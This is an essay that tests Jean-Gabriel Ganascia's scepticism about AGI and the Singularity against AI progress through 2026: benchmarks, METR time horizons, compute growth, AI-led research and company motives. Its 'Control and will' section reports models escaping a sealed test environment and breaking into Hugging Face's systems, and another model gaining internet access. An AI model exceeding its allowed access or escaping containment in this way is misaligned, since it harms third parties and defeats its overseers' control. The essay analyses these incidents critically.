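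In March 2023 Bengio, Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), they wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the letter, they asked whether people should develop "non-human minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace humans.

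Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that he strongly disagreed with the demand for a six-month pause on the largest models. He said that in all his years of working on AI, he had "never seen a 'non-human mind'", which is an odd reply because the question was whether to build one. He also remembered the demand as a call to stop generative AI, which would be much broader.

Not all the signatories shared the outlook Ganascia was attacking. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he disagreed with much of what people had written about existential and long-term risks. He thought harm to people alive today was far more tangible and should not be put aside.

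Ganascia's harshest criticism was of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had not signed the letter. He interprets Altman's claim that machines will take over as an expert telling the public that they know nothing and should leave everything to him. Ganascia said that machines will not become autonomous and that "it's Mr Sam Altman we need to be wary of". He accused Altman of mesmerising people and hiding his intentions behind a smokescreen. He was applying to Altman the image of the arsonist firefighter that he had used in 2017. But the pause would have held back OpenAI before almost anyone else, so the letter is a poor example of a company sounding the alarm for its own benefit.

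He was equally worried by Musk's plan to protect people from AI by putting chips in their brains. He had already told La Réserve Magazine that whoever controlled such a device could erase a person's memory or implant anything he liked in it. In 2024 he called the prospect "the worst dictatorship we've ever imagined". This danger depends on who owns the device, and it would be just as serious if no machine ever acquired a will.

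### Since October 2024

The 2024 interview is Ganascia's last well-documented position on AGI. He has continued to speak about AI, but the available notices give only his topics, not what he said. In February 2025, as Paris prepared to host an international AI summit, he was a guest on a radio programme about whether strong AI was scientifically plausible. SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, announced the programme in *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025). That October, LaBRI's *Interview in the Science et Vie Special Issue on AI* (2025) mentioned a joint interview with him on the ethics of conversational agents. He was scheduled to give a talk in April 2026 on generating and detecting fake news at a workshop in Dubai, according to The Web Conference's *AiOfAi 2026*. There is no known statement from him on AI agents that work unsupervised for long periods, or on the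 extinction warnings of autumn 2026.

French public bodies have continued to seek his advice. A 2026 biography, *jean gabriel ganascia*, describes him as professor emeritus and chair of the ethics committee of France Travail, the national employment agency. These posts show official confidence in him on ethics rather than agreement about the Singularity. The official statement closest to his view is still the parliamentary report of March 2017, which criticises "dystopian prophetism". The biography gives *L'I.A. expliquée aux humains* ("AI Explained to Humans", 2024) as his most recent book for general readers.

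Ganascia's scepticism was common among French researchers. The free-software association April transcribed a March 2018 debate at the Sorbonne as *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018). There Jean Ponce, a specialist in computer vision, said that people had been talking about the Singularity since the 1980s and that he saw no evidence it was any closer than twenty years before. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, suspected Musk of using fear to raise money. Benjamin Bayart, who campaigns for internet freedoms, complained that fantasy and business had pushed politics out of the discussion, which is much the same as Ganascia's complaint.

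People in France still make this case. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview with Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works at Inria, France's national computer science institute. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term and thought it very harmful for such talk to become the dominant discourse.

Other French scholars are sceptical about AGI but do not find that especially reassuring. Andler and Khamassi's *Où nous mène l'intelligence artificielle d'aujourd'hui ?* (2026) accepts that AGI may never arrive, but argues that we can still foresee AI even more powerful than today's. It identifies combining AI with robotics as one of the most fertile directions of current research.

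## His claims checked against AI up to December 2026

Ganascia rarely attached a date or a test to his claims, so checking one means first deciding what would have counted against it.

### Reasoning outside familiar cases

Ganascia said in 2024 that language models go completely wrong as soon as the situation changes slightly. A model that did well on problems unlike those it was trained on would be evidence against this claim.

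Andler and Khamassi (2025) make the same objection more carefully in *IA, quo vadis ?*, an October 2025 version of the chapter on where AI is heading. They write that a model cannot handle a task too far from the examples in its training data, and that such tasks are far from rare. When they asked ChatGPT how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours, it answered thirty hours. They credit the argument to the AI researcher François Chollet, who also created the ARC-AGI tests, so the latest of those tests is a good way to check it.

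ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and elsewhere gives 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The standard scores are fairer evidence against Ganascia because people did less to help the model. A model that failed whenever the situation shifted could not reach these scores, though they are still below what people can do.

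AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest set of problems in a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

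Ganascia's remark was a reasonable description of many failures in 2024. But he attributed those failures to the programs selecting words by probability, and if that were the cause, the failures should have persisted. They have become much rarer, even though the programs still select words by probability.

Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and Andler and Khamassi distinguish three. In the weakest sense, an AGI can do any informational task that humans can do, as long as the task can be stated and answered in ordinary language and the answer can be scored. In a stronger sense, it can do everything human intelligence can do, and in the strongest, it has the same kind of intelligence as a person. The 2026 results bring models close to the first. They provide less evidence about the second, which includes what people learn from handling things. Andler and Khamassi imagine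 asking whether a man weighing 120 kilograms can carry a solid wooden table for eight by himself with a ten-litre pot of water on it. He may be strong enough, but the pot will slide off unless someone holds the other end.

In The UNESCO Courier, Ganascia described AGI as the product of a fertile imagination, "at least for now". The qualification was wise, because researchers can now measure how far AI is from AGI in the weakest sense, and the distance is small.

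### New ideas

The claim that machines only process what people give them would be wrong if a machine solved a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve. Machines did this several times in November 2026.

On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, called them the field's two big open problems. The first solution is an algorithm that is efficient however long the numbers in the data are, whereas the number of arithmetic steps in earlier efficient methods could grow with the number of digits. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the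 edges always joins any two corners of the many-dimensional shapes that such constraints define. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted the disproof.

A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. Their method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

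These results refute the claim that machines generate no knowledge, which Leroux and Larivée drew from Ganascia's book. They also meet Ganascia's 2022 standard for knowledge, because the machine supplied the proof. The programs had learned from human mathematics, but that is no reason to deny that they produced knowledge, since the mathematicians who failed to solve the problems had learned from it too.

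Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, had argued in September that that summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked (*主張：「超知能」近づく？*, "Opinion: is 'superintelligence' approaching?", 2026). They were writing before the November results, and their objection is hard to extend to problems that had been open for decades.

People still chose the problems, and Andler and Khamassi think finding a new and interesting problem is a separate ability from solving one. The evidence that AI can find such problems is much weaker. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful.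 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier clearly below it.

Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Fiction is an extreme case. Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that machines would not start writing great novels, and no machine-written novel has that reputation so far. But readers can take decades to agree that a novel is great, so his claim may not be refuted for some time even if it is false.

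### Exponential trends

Ganascia's warning that a trend can stop is true of any trend, so nothing since 2017 could have refuted it. It is more useful to check whether the trends did stop.

METR's time horizons give the clearest trend in what models can do. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50 percent. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Moore's law gives a factor of only 1.8 over those twenty months.

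The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

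METR points out that its tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success, and that the people it timed lacked the background an employee would have. Ordinary work is messier, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of somebody's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters who turn a benchmark trend directly into a date for superintelligence repeat the mistake that Ganascia found in Kurzweil.

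The world's AI computing power has also grown much faster than Moore's law predicts. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law. Moore's law applies to a single chip, whereas the total also depends on how many chips people buy and how well engineers design them for AI. If each chip had improved only at the pace of Moore's law, the number in use would have had to grow about 2.3-fold a year to produce that total growth.

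Much of this growth therefore comes from spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure amounts to almost $40 billion a year, about ninety times the 2023 total. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would bring spending to roughly $2.5 trillion a year, so the growth has to slow fairly soon.

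There are signs that growth is already slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, slower than during a surge in 2023. But chips are also getting better at the work AI agents require. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

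Kurzweil's calculation is about how much computing power $1,000 buys, so none of this supports it. A company that spends ninety times as much can have far more computing power even if chips get no cheaper.

Ganascia made a bolder claim about hardware in the book. Diop (2023), in *On being translated by machines*, quotes him as writing that there is "no direct link" between machines' computing power and their ability to simulate intelligence. Taken literally, this is right, since running the same chess program on a faster computer does not teach it to do anything else. But Ganascia also wrote in The UNESCO Courier that more powerful machines had made it possible to apply deep learning to enormous quantities of data, and he credited this with the revival of AI since 2010. The link may be indirect, but companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power for AI because of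 it.

### Machines that help to design machines

When an interviewer suggested that machines might reprogram themselves, Ganascia replied that this was just machine learning and nothing new. He would be wrong if machines took over a growing share of the research that produces their successors and progress sped up as a result.

The first has begun. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the increase is hard to doubt.

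There is also evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

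Caution about the cause is reasonable. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent went on at the old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), close to the bottom of METR's range. To reach a factor of two, Claude must also be speeding up the work that people lead, or something else, such as more computing power, must be contributing.

Each gain in Good's loop has to bring about the next, so one acceleration is not enough. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This bears directly on Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find, but outsiders cannot check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

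Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, denies that today's models improve themselves at all. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing permanent from what it does, and making it smarter takes another training run. This is correct about any single model. But Good's machine only needed to design a better machine, not to alter itself, and a model with fixed weights can help with that.

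Michael I. Jordan is more sceptical. In Cerf's interview he summarises the case made by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as three steps: researchers understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make endless copies and combine what they all learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Current models support his doubt about the last step, because their weights are fixed during use and the copies do not pool their experience as they go. His doubt about the first step may not matter much, because engineers built these models without understanding the brain.

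Ganascia was wrong to treat self-improvement as nothing new. In the machine learning he had in mind, a program adjusts its own settings, which is different from carrying out research on its successor. He has given no argument that such research must stop at any particular point.

### Control and will

Ganascia's central claim, as he put it in The UNESCO Courier, is that machines lack a will and stay "subjugated to the objectives that we have assigned to them". The events of 2026 affect the claim about will differently from the claim about control.

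OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. In July the company had disclosed a more serious incident, in which two models left a sealed environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So people can lose control of what a machine does, at least for a time, and others can suffer the consequences. "Subjugated" is therefore too strong a word for these machines, although the pause shows that OpenAI could still stop them.

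Neither incident is evidence that AI has a will. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, and they may have pursued it by means that nobody intended. Jordan blames bad engineering. He told Cerf that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions to see how bad they could get. Gebru and Bender likewise blame the hacking on poor security, and object that talk of a "runaway" model shifts blame for the manufacturer's failures onto its product. If they are right, Ganascia's denial that AI has a will still holds, but it is less reassuring than he wanted, because bad engineering was enough to cause a break-in.

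Andler and Khamassi explain how a machine can disobey without wanting anything. A language model's answers are probabilistic, so a model told never to choose an action that endangers a person will occasionally choose one anyway, even if it does well on average. They also distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck has the derived kind, because it picks its own route but an operator decided on the mission.

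Research has nevertheless given machines more control over their intermediate goals. Andler and Khamassi describe robots searching for the exit of a maze. The programmer knows the exit is to the north and rewards robots for getting nearer to it, but the only route first goes a long way south, so the reward eliminates every robot that might have found the exit. Adding a reward for trying new paths solves the problem. Yann LeCun, who in 2017 left the question of machine intentions to philosophers and futurologists, proposed in 2022 to build machines with intrinsic motivation that decide for themselves what is worth exploring.

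People still set the final goal in all these cases. Andler and Khamassi think fears that machines will subjugate or exterminate us are exaggerated. Like Ganascia, they suggest that an AI would be truly dangerous only if it were fully autonomous, though they also worry about people misusing it. The break-in is evidence against that view as a general claim, because an AI with only derived autonomy harmed a third party. It does not show whether such an AI could threaten humanity as a whole.

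No known system has adopted a final aim that nobody gave it and held on to it against its makers' wishes, so Ganascia's claim about will has held up. But he never described what a machine with a will would do differently from one that pursues an assigned goal too persistently, so it is unclear what could have refuted him.

### The companies' motives

Ganascia's charge that AI companies are arsonist firefighters gained many new supporters in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported over 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories share Ganascia's accusation but reject his conclusion,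 because they believe that AI could destroy humanity.

Jacob Coxon's resignation fits his theory less well. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This would be strange publicity for Anthropic, since the warning named the company as part of the danger. Jordan argues that people who resign like this already have their stock options, and that they get attention and a feeling of virtue. That may be true of some of them, but he offered no evidence about Coxon, and such motives would not make the warning false.

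Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay can put a company behind in a race, which counts against the idea that its warnings are only talk. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Jordan had already called the industry's appeals to slow down "theater" in early October. He predicted that companies with shareholders would use safety as an excuse for missing their targets, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

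The charge of inconsistency is therefore well supported, and better than it was in 2017. The charge of insincerity is not well supported, because a company could build something it sincerely thinks is dangerous if it expects a rival to build it anyway, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that company from an insincere one.

### The forecasters' dates

Vinge's thirty-year period ended in 2023 and the human era has continued, but his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. He expected computer performance to level off in the early 2000s if he was wrong, and it did not.

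Some people think the Singularity has already happened. Paul Jorion, an anthropologist and economist who has worked in AI, dates it to 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. In his interview with Ribot (2024), *With AI, we have invented a machine*, he defined it as the point at which people lose control of technology because something more intelligent exists, and technology keeps developing by itself. Part of his evidence was a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 found a sentence about pizza toppings among many technical documents and replied that somebody had probably put it there as a joke or to test its attention.

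That was an impressive response, but it does not show that technology had begun developing by itself. Jorion's date was too early by his own definition. Two years after GPT-4, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and by Anthropic's own estimate, people still led most of its research in August 2026.

Sam Altman similarly announced on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter replied in Mapping Ignorance that Vinge's definition requires machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. Progress is roughly twice as fast as before, and laboratories can still pause their training runs, so current AI does not meet that definition.

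Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity, have not yet arrived. The first looks much less reckless than it did when Ganascia published his book. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, but one of his supporting forecasts has already failed. He expected engineers to have copied the brain's methods from scans by the mid-2020s. They instead trained neural networks on enormous quantities of text, and Andler and Khamassi observe that generative AI has advanced without drawing on cognitive science.
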